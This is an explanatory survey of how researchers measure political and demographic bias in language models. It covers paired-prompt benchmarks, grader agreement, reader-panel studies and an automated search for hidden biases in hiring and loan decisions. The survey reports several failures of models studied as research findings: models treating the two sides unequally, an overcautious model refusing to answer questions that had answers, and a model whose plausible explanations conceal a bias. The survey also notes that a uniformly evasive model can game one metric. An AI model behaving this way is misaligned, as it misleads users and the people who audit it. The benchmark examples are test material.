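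Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers and grades them on three criteria. *Even-handedness* is whether the answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats and counterarguments. *Refusals* are answers that decline the request. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The small gaps near the top mean little, partly because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

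The scores for opposing perspectives were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and between 31% and 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, but it is not obviously so, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to contain the other side's case. Röttger and colleagues classify adding perspectives that the user did not ask for as a mild distortion, so including opposing views can improve a model's score in Anthropic's evaluation and count against it in theirs.

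Anthropic still runs the test on new models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's test results, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 declined 4.7% of requests, the fewest of the three, and offered opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. When all of a company's models score about the same, the test can still be used to detect a model that gets worse, but it is little help in telling which one is best.

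### One topic, five slants

People don't always ask political questions in neutral terms, so OpenAI's evaluation varies how its questions are slanted. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the charged liberal one describes border policy as racist militarization.

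The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on each of OpenAI's five forms of bias, including personal opinions and one-sided coverage, and then gives an overall score. A score of 0 is almost impossible to get, since even OpenAI's own examples of ideal answers score above 0. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The scores have no natural unit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

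OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Biased answers most often stated an opinion as the model's own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones. The models may respond differently to the two sides, but some of the difference could come from the questions' subjects or from how provocative each question is. In a set about family life, for example, the charged liberal question concerns reproductive rights and the charged conservative one concerns young women who don't want children.

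OpenAI's grader scores each answer by itself, so it can show how the user's tone affects the answer. It is less suited to finding unequal treatment, which shows up only when two answers are compared.

### Scoring tone and helpfulness separately

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Polarized Contrastive Pairs, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released in May 2026. The test uses 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, whereas Anthropic mostly pairs opposing positions on one issue. The model gets requests to argue for and against each subject.

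One example pairs a request to criticize Christianity with the same request about Islam. For Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, including colonialism, persecution and resistance to science. For Islam, it first declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion", then gave a shorter critique of blasphemy laws in some countries, theocratic government and extremist movements, with reminders that Muslims vary widely. It placed much of the blame on Christianity and its institutions in the first answer, but on particular governments and movements in the second.

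Two graders score such a pair. The *sentiment consistency* grader reads both answers together and looks for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. It rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The *helpfulness consistency* grader reads each answer separately and rates it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The table shows how some invented answers to the two requests might score if the three grades count as 0, ½ and 1, where 1 means no bias or a helpful answer.

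| Answers to the two requests | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Both say only that religion is a sensitive subject on which people disagree | 100% | 0% |
| A full critique of Christianity and a guarded critique of Islam | 0% | 75% |
| Full critiques of both, with similar tone and care | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows why a uniformly cautious model passes one measure and fails the other. Its two answers are equally bland, so the sentiment grader finds no difference, but neither contains the criticism the user asked for. If sentiment consistency were the only measure, a developer could get a perfect score by making the model useless on every political topic.

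Phan and colleagues say that the opposite shortcut also fails, because a model that simply adopts the framing of each request will score high on helpfulness but low on sentiment. This claim is harder to derive from the definitions. If a model attacked both religions equally harshly, a grader looking for differences between its answers should find few.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is also a little misleading, because the score is an average over single answers. A model that helps fully with every request from the left and refuses every request from the right would get 50%, as would a model that partially helps everyone. The score measures how much a model helps overall, so one has to look at the two sides separately to see whether it helps them equally.

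### Why one model gets 90% and 40%

Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests, so the two tests can be compared on the same models.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's requests) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

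A developer could truthfully advertise a model as 90% even-handed even though the same model scores below 50% on consistency, partly because some tests are stricter than others. Anthropic notes that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass, and says that it aimed for a middle course. A grader working from a list of 38 techniques has many more chances to find a difference.

The percentages also measure different things. Even-handedness is roughly a pass rate, while sentiment consistency is an average grade, so GPT-5.5's 38% for sentiment consistency is not the share of its pairs that were fair. If the grades are evenly spaced, a model that showed slight bias in every pair would score 50%, and GPT-5.5 could score 38% by showing slight bias in 76% of pairs and frequent bias in the rest.

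Finally, some pairs are more comparable than others. Essays for and against a policy concern the same facts, so a large difference in quality is suspicious. But Obama and Reagan had different careers, and Islam and Christianity have different histories, so fair answers about them should differ to some extent. It is hard to say how much, so it would be a mistake to treat 100% as the target. I would therefore trust the sentiment scores more for comparing models than for measuring how biased they are.

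Caution can raise one kind of score and lower the other. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the system prompt that Anthropic publishes to encourage even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount. Their training method, Political Consistency Training, raised both scores in a small model. A similar trade-off appears in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, on a multiple-choice test of social bias. On questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people of different ages was forgetful, Sonnet 5 correctly chose "unknown" 98.6% of the time. When the text did contain the answer, its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because it still said the answer could not be determined.

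### What the large audits found

*IssueBench* tested eight models available in November 2024, so its scores are out of date. With neutral framing, every model had a clear stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each of those issues got the same label. GPT-4o mini had a clear stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was usually neutral on 69 of these and usually for or against on the other 111. Most people would want some of these stances, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. GPT-4o mini wrote balanced texts about the ethics of abortion, but it wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which also divide Americans.

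The names of the issues may explain part of this contrast. "The reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal, so a text about it naturally explains why people pursue it, whereas "the ethics of abortion" names a debate. Comparing the models with voters is more informative. For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues had answers from users of a political website who described themselves as Democrats or Republicans. They placed voters and models on a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour). The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and about 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, while the models were clearly opposed.

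Bruinsma and colleagues applied the same approach to the Swedish election of September 2026. In the weeks before the vote, they combined 107 policy proposals with 77 templates and three framings, and sent every combination to six models, making 148,302 requests in total. Most of the proposals came from online voting guides, which also record where each of the eight parties in parliament stands.

The "neutral" requests were not entirely neutral. One, for example, asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording probably explains why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. It also makes it hard to interpret the finding that Grok wrote mostly one-sided supportive texts on 50 proposals and GPT on only two, because Grok may have followed the wording more literally.

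Comparisons on particular issues are more convincing, because every model received the same wording. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok took the conservative side both times, whereas a model that just went along with the wording would have supported both proposals. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting people with dual citizenship and of imprisoning children.

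Chalmers University of Technology announced the study in October under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Positions were scored from −2 to +2, and all six models were, on average, closest to the Social Democrats. But the guides never place a party at 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the one that most often took mild positions. The actual distances were between 1.45 and 1.92. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so Bruinsma's own summary, "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," is safer.

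Aldahoul and colleagues used 1,019 of people's real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whereas both audits used requests that researchers had assembled. They sent the first substantive question from each conversation to five other models. Three graders (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral) saw the original answer and the five new ones in random order, without the models' names. They labelled each answer as conservative, liberal or neutral, and the majority label was used. The table covers the 883 conversations for which all three graders gave usable labels.

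| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

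Every model leaned liberal on balance, most clearly on topics such as criminal justice, racial equality and economic inequality. This is good evidence that the lean found with questionnaires also appears in ordinary answers. The lean is much weaker there, though, since 64% to 81% of each model's answers were neutral. Individual models also rank differently on the two kinds of test. OpenAI's models are among the most liberal on survey questions, but their original answers here had the smallest lean.

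Grok gave the largest share of conservative answers and a fairly high share of liberal ones, so its net lean is small. About a third of its conservative answers came from requests for alternate histories involving the Nazis, where the graders labelled 59.4% of its texts conservative. It is doubtful that a story in which Germany wins the war is "conservative" in the sense that applies to tax policy, but the graders had no better option among the three available labels.

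### Beyond one American exchange

Most of these tests use a single request and a single answer. Phan and colleagues point out that a user might reveal a political opinion during a conversation about something else, and that the model might then become more or less helpful over many turns. A test with one request cannot detect this. In the Chalmers announcement, Bruinsma similarly notes that regular users have a history with their chatbot, which the Swedish study left out. *PoliticsBench* (2026) is one attempt to go beyond single requests, using role-played scenarios that continue over several turns.

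The focus on the United States is easier to fix. *Clash of Languages* used a version of Anthropic's method on 12,318 pairs of texts in 16 languages, and the grader found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics, with only 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. In the study's measurements of neutral texts, differences related to language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and differences related to the model for only 12%. No language was consistently further to one side, so a developer can't correct the problem with one adjustment per language. Some of the effect may come from the translated phrases, because all the models received the same translations.

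An American test would also leave out political divisions in other countries. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports that a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found leading chatbots far more willing to criticize democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. A model could have this bias even if it treated Democrats and Republicans identically.

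### How far to trust the graders

Anthropic and OpenAI each graded their own models with one of their own models: Anthropic's main grader was a Claude model and OpenAI's was a GPT model. The published results show no obvious favouritism. Claude ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above the Claude models. GPT-5.5, which Phan and colleagues used as their grader, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast better scores for sentiment consistency than it gave itself. But even without favouritism, a company chooses the criteria and trains its models to meet them, so a high score shows that the training worked by the company's own standard, which outsiders may not share. Anthropic has released its requests and grading instructions, so others can at least rerun the test with a different grader.

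The usual remedy is to use graders from other laboratories, but this can be hard to arrange. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, Anthropic and Mistral supplied both graders and tested models, although the authors write that their three graders came from laboratories not represented among the tested models. OpenAI's models had written the original answers. The overlap did not obviously benefit any laboratory, since Mistral's model came out as the most liberal.

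Changing the grader can also raise or lower the scores. In *Clash of Languages*, three graders from different developers rated the same pairs, and the share they judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but the same topics scored worst with all three. Phan and colleagues also found that the ranking of models stayed the same with other graders. Rankings and problem topics therefore seem to depend less on the choice of grader than the percentages do.

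Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same even-handedness verdict as GPT-5 92% of the time and as Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. People who made similar comparisons agreed in only 85% of cases. The GPT-5 and Claude graders differed most when grading Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex, or in which one side's case was visibly better argued. Claude, given the same instructions, marked such pairs as uneven.

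How often AI graders agree with each other varies widely between studies. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of graders agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral only 61% to 72% of the time. Agreement also depends on the topic. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports agreement among three graders of 0.91 (1 is perfect) on answers to template-based requests, but only 0.60 on those about Russia and Ukraine. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which compared four graders, pairs disagreed on 10% to 22% of 300 conversations, mostly in borderline cases between neutral and a slight lean.

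The replay study had an average kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can make graders look worse than they are when nearly all answers deserve the same label. In *Polistemics* (2026), three graders checked answers for impartiality and passed 96.6% of them. Two graders who handed out passes at that rate at random would agree 93.4% of the time. The real graders were unanimous on 93% of items, which works out at about 95.3% agreement for an average pair, so

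kappa = (0.953 − 0.934) / (1 − 0.934) ≈ 0.29

This looks poor, even though the graders rarely disagreed. Most answers in the replay study were neutral, so the same effect lowers its kappa somewhat. But that cannot fully explain the low kappa, because the three graders were unanimous on only 51.6% to 63.5% of answers. The label on any single answer is therefore unreliable. Averages over 883 conversations are much more reliable, since random errors partly cancel. Large differences, such as the one between Mistral and the original answers, are unlikely to be noise, but the gap of less than one point between Grok and the original answers could easily be noise.

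Errors that all graders share do not cancel out, and high agreement between graders cannot reveal them. If most chat models lean left when they have to choose, several of them might rate the same mildly left-leaning text as neutral and agree perfectly. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant link between models' questionnaire scores and their errors in judging news articles, which is some evidence against a simple version of this worry. But that study compared models with each other, so it would not detect an error common to all of them. Detecting one requires readers with different politics, and so far the main check against people has been on the narrower question of whether a grader can identify if a text supports or opposes something. The hand-labelled answers in *IssueBench* show that it can, while the equivalent check for the Swedish study, on 540 answers, was unfinished when the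 results came out. Whether a text is *fair* is harder to judge, and Democrats and Republicans may not agree on it.

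## How readers of different parties judge the answers

Researchers can also ask Democrats and Republicans whether an answer favours one of the parties. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this with 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models. They measured slant as readers perceived it, so they did not have to define the political centre themselves.

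### The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall

The researchers asked every model questions on 30 political topics, including tariffs, school vouchers, gun control and birthright citizenship. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias.

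The researchers averaged these judgements into a slant score for each model, with negative scores for a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. For example, if each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic lean, +1 for a Republican lean and 0 for no lean, a score of −0.17 could come from 35% of judgements finding a Democratic lean, 18% a Republican one and 47% neither. Across 30 topics, readers saw a Democratic lean in o3's answers on 27 and no lean on three. In Gemini's answers, they saw a Democratic lean on six topics, a Republican lean on three and no lean on 21.

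*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats perceived a smaller one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times as large as Google's. The second largest was that of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output. The average perceived slant for Google and DeepSeek was indistinguishable from neutral.

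When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning, Gemini's as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a second run with models released by late summer 2025. This time Grok had the largest left slant, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable one. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the parties.

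### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers also tried to reduce the perceived slant by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Readers perceived less slant in them, especially Republican readers, and rated them as better and more trustworthy. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

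Some of the improvement may come from tone, since a model can add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer without making it any fairer. But in the death penalty example, Gemini's neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides, so the content changed too.

Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they judged unslanted higher in quality than answers they judged slanted, even towards their own side. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans do not want an AI that echoes their politics. Another possible explanation is that people often fail to notice slant in an answer they agree with. Some of the answers that Republicans considered unslanted might be ones that Democrats would call conservative. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to decide the slant of an answer themselves before showing it to anyone.

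### Approval from people who disagree

Stray and colleagues tested their definition of neutrality, which rests on approval from both sides, with 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts about 20 issues and deliberately included emotionally charged ones. Five models answered as they normally would. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

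Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing where it came from. The researchers grouped people by their position on the issue rather than by party, because many people hold a mixture of liberal and conservative views. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, were only weakly related to people's position on the main liberal-conservative divide. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves).

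| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals approved of four of the five models' answers more than conservatives did, as one would expect from the earlier study. Grok is the exception, with only a small gap between the two groups. The gap is small because liberals liked Grok's answers less, while conservatives approved of them no more than of GPT's.

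The political lean of the answers also varied by issue. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most models' normal answers were more popular with conservatives. Grok's normal answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and more to conservatives on deportation.

People approved most of answers that argued for their own side, which counts against Hall's more optimistic reading. The preference was small, however, with each side's approval only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer. The drop was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. Some readers objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this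 coin" about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

When people saw a balanced answer instead of one written to argue for their own side, their agreement that the answer was "fair" fell by 2% or less. So readers who agree with a one-sided answer find it about as fair as a balanced one. A company that surveyed only its satisfied users could easily conclude that a heavily slanted model was fair, and would find the slant only by asking people on the other side.

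### What the Washington Post counted

In June 2026, Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* reused questions from this line of research to test six models. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the models had to answer in 30 words, with personalization turned off. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. No panel of readers rated the answers, so the test does not show what Democrats or Republicans thought of them.

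| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its Arya model as built on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers gave only the left-leaning side. Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, compared with 43% for Claude. Grok's one-sided answers went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so Mediaite's description of Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models is misleading for Grok.

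The percentages are hard to apply to ordinary use because answers were limited to 30 words, or about two short sentences. A model that would normally spend a paragraph on each side has to leave material out. Gemini's results show that both sides can fit, so the differences between models are informative. But ChatGPT's 80% rate of one-sided answers may not apply to its normal political answers.

The labels are open to dispute too. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Many conservatives would also oppose conquest, so leaving out arguments for it is poor evidence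 of a liberal slant. The coding also ignores emphasis, so a model that always mentioned both sides could get a perfect score for balance even if it always recommended the liberal policy.

### How much perception can establish

One possible problem with asking readers to judge answers is the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see even balanced coverage as hostile to their own side. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) discusses this effect, a term associated with work by Vallone and colleagues in 1985. If readers judge chatbots in the same way, a balanced answer could still get a bad score.

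However, this effect can't explain the main result of the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which is that Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans that the answers slanted left. If each side simply saw hostility everywhere, Democrats would have reported a right slant. The effect may help explain why Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did, so the size of a slant score is less trustworthy than its direction.

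A more serious objection is that an accurate answer may sound like one party when the facts favour that party's position. Democrats and Republicans may both correctly notice the resemblance, but their agreement wouldn't show that the answer is unfair. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. This reply works well for the death penalty but less well for tariffs, whose effect on prices is partly a factual question.

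Accurate answers will often contradict what readers believe. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,414 Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and about 93% believed at least one. A developer who trained a model only to seem unslanted would have a reason to make it vague on all six. Hall accepts that neutrality is "not a panacea" and gives an example from February 2024, when Gemini would not say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets had. Hall argues that a model should set out the trade-offs when a question turns on values, and state the conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. Developers would then have to decide which questions belong in which group, and they can't use readers' ratings to settle that.

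The main argument for judging bias by how readers perceive it is that people stop listening to a source they consider biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 people out of one of six beliefs they held. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the claim fell by 0.86 points in this group and by 1.20 points among people who got no warning, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. It also lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to have another such conversation by 0.20 standard deviations.

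The same experiment shows that ratings of a named chatbot depend partly on what people have heard about the company. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, yet the warning made people of both parties more likely to call it biased against them. This makes perception a weaker measure of bias and is a good reason to hide the models' names, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did in their study and Stray and colleagues did in theirs.

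Readers' ratings also have the advantage that no developer controls them. Hall compares companies that grade their own models to students marking their own exams. The researchers who run a survey still choose its questions, though, so it is not free of outside judgement. (Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta, which makes Llama, on unrelated matters.)

### Why readers and AI graders disagree

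A company's own grader and readers can disagree widely about how biased its models are. In 2025, OpenAI applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. That same year, readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted of any company's.

Much of this difference arises because OpenAI's figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, while the readers saw only answers to contentious questions. If one response in 100 were political (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. The two results also concern partly different models.

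Graders check an answer against set criteria, while readers report which side it seems to favour. An answer can meet all the criteria and still seem to favour one side because of the arguments it includes. Grimmer says that models could become more neutral when told to, but could not assess bias in the way the participants did. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, so a grader will not always find less bias than readers do.

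The type of request matters at least as much. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests, but in the *Washington Post* test it gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. These results are compatible because Anthropic's requests usually specify which side to argue, while the *Post*'s test left the choice of arguments to the model.

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall suggests that companies could regularly survey small groups of users and train an AI to predict their ratings, but said in 2025 that models could not yet do this accurately.

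## Automated search for biases nobody listed in advance

Questionnaires, paired prompts and panels of readers can detect bias only on the topics that researchers thought to include. Someone testing a loan model for racism may not check whether it prefers applicants who write formally. One way around this is to have a language model propose biases to test for, and then run an experiment on each proposal.

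The idea grew out of model-written evaluations, which Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022. They had language models write large numbers of test questions, though people still chose the behaviours to test. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent tool of this kind. A researcher names one behaviour, and the software generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. This saves a lot of work, but the researcher must already know which behaviour to look for.

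### How the search proposes and tests a bias

Arcuschin and colleagues designed a search for biases that doesn't start from a list, and used it to find that Claude Sonnet 4 favored loan applicants from minority religions. They ran the search on three yes-or-no tasks: whether to interview a candidate for a software job (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student to university (1,500 applications).

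The software first groups a task's inputs into 10 clusters by similarity and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 examples and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as the tone of an application. It is prompted to consider what a biased or malicious person might pick up on. o3 isn't shown the tested model's decisions, so it can't tailor its proposals to accidental patterns in them. For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an input and another for removing it.

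A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to write two versions of each input. To test for sex bias, for example, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" and leave the rest of the résumé alone. A third model, GPT-5.2, then checks up to 100 pairs per concept for any other change that could affect the decision. The researchers drop the concept if fewer than 75% of those pairs are free of such changes.

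This check removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. It is hard to change just one thing about a résumé. When GPT-4.1-mini made a résumé longer, it also added achievements, and when it replaced Harvard with a community college, it also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower one. An edit meant to make a candidate seem older also gave the candidate a longer career, so that test of age bias was never run. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale and differed from GPT-5.2 by more than one point on 20% of them, so the check probably missed some bad edits.

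The tested model then makes a decision on each original input and explains its reasoning. The researchers drop any concept that more than 30% of the explanations cite as a reason. To test the remaining concepts, they have the model decide on both versions of each input, starting with about 200 pairs and adding more in later stages.

### When a difference counts

Let D⁺ be the pairs in which the model says yes only to the version with the concept, and D⁻ the pairs in which it says yes only to the version without it. Arcuschin and colleagues call the concept an *unverbalized bias* if it meets two conditions:

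1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would plausibly explain.
2. The model's reasoning cites the concept in no more than 30% of the pairs in D⁺ and D⁻.

Under the second condition, even dismissing the concept as irrelevant counts as citing it. Merely repeating it from the application does not.

For the first condition, the researchers use McNemar's test, which ignores every pair where the decision stayed the same. A model can change its decision through randomness alone, but if the concept has no effect, such flips should go in each direction about equally often. With b flips one way and c the other, the test computes

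(b − c)² / (b + c)

In an invented example, a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications, each with a formal and a casual version. It approves 160 applicants only when they write formally and 100 only when they write casually. Formal writing therefore raises the approval rate by (160 − 100) / 2,500, or 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test statistic is 60² / 260 = 13.8. If formality made no difference, a value at least this high would come up about once in 5,000 tests.

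The search runs many tests, however, and at the usual 5% threshold, 100 concepts with no effect would produce about five false positives. The researchers therefore divide the 5% by the number of concepts, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 concepts, the test statistic must exceed 12.1 instead of 3.8.

| Yes only with the concept | Yes only without it | Effect (points) | Statistic | Significant if tested alone | Significant among 100 concepts |
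|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 100 | 2.4 | 13.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 160 | 115 | 1.8 | 7.4 | Yes | No |
| 70 | 50 | 0.8 | 3.3 | No | No |

The concept in the second row may well be a real bias. A strict correction keeps false alarms rare but misses some weak effects.

Testing every concept on every input would be expensive, so the search can stop early. It accepts a concept early if the test statistic exceeds 12.1 / t, where t is the fraction of inputs used so far. The threshold is 24.2 at the halfway point. After 200 of 2,500 pairs it is about 151, so more than 150 of the 200 decisions would have to flip, nearly all in the same direction. The search abandons a concept if simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Early stopping cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study, or $97 for each bias found.

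### Hiring, loans and admissions

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many models had each unverbalized bias and the range of its effect in percentage points.

| Task | In favour of women | In favour of racial or ethnic minorities | Other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | Spanish speakers: 1 model (4.0) |
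| Loans | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | Good English: 3 models (2.1–4.8); formal tone: 2 models (3.3–4.4); minority religions: 1 model (3.7) |
| Admissions | 3 models (2.6–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) | None |

All the sex effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination against disadvantaged groups may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after that training. The hiring results come from a single software job, and the bias might run in a different direction for nurses or chief executives.

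In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reports an annual income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejects the application that describes the janitor as Caucasian, citing an exceptionally high income for the job and possible fraud. It approves the one that describes the janitor as African American, citing the same figure as a strong income. Each explanation looks sensible by itself, so a bank employee checking one decision at a time would probably accept either.

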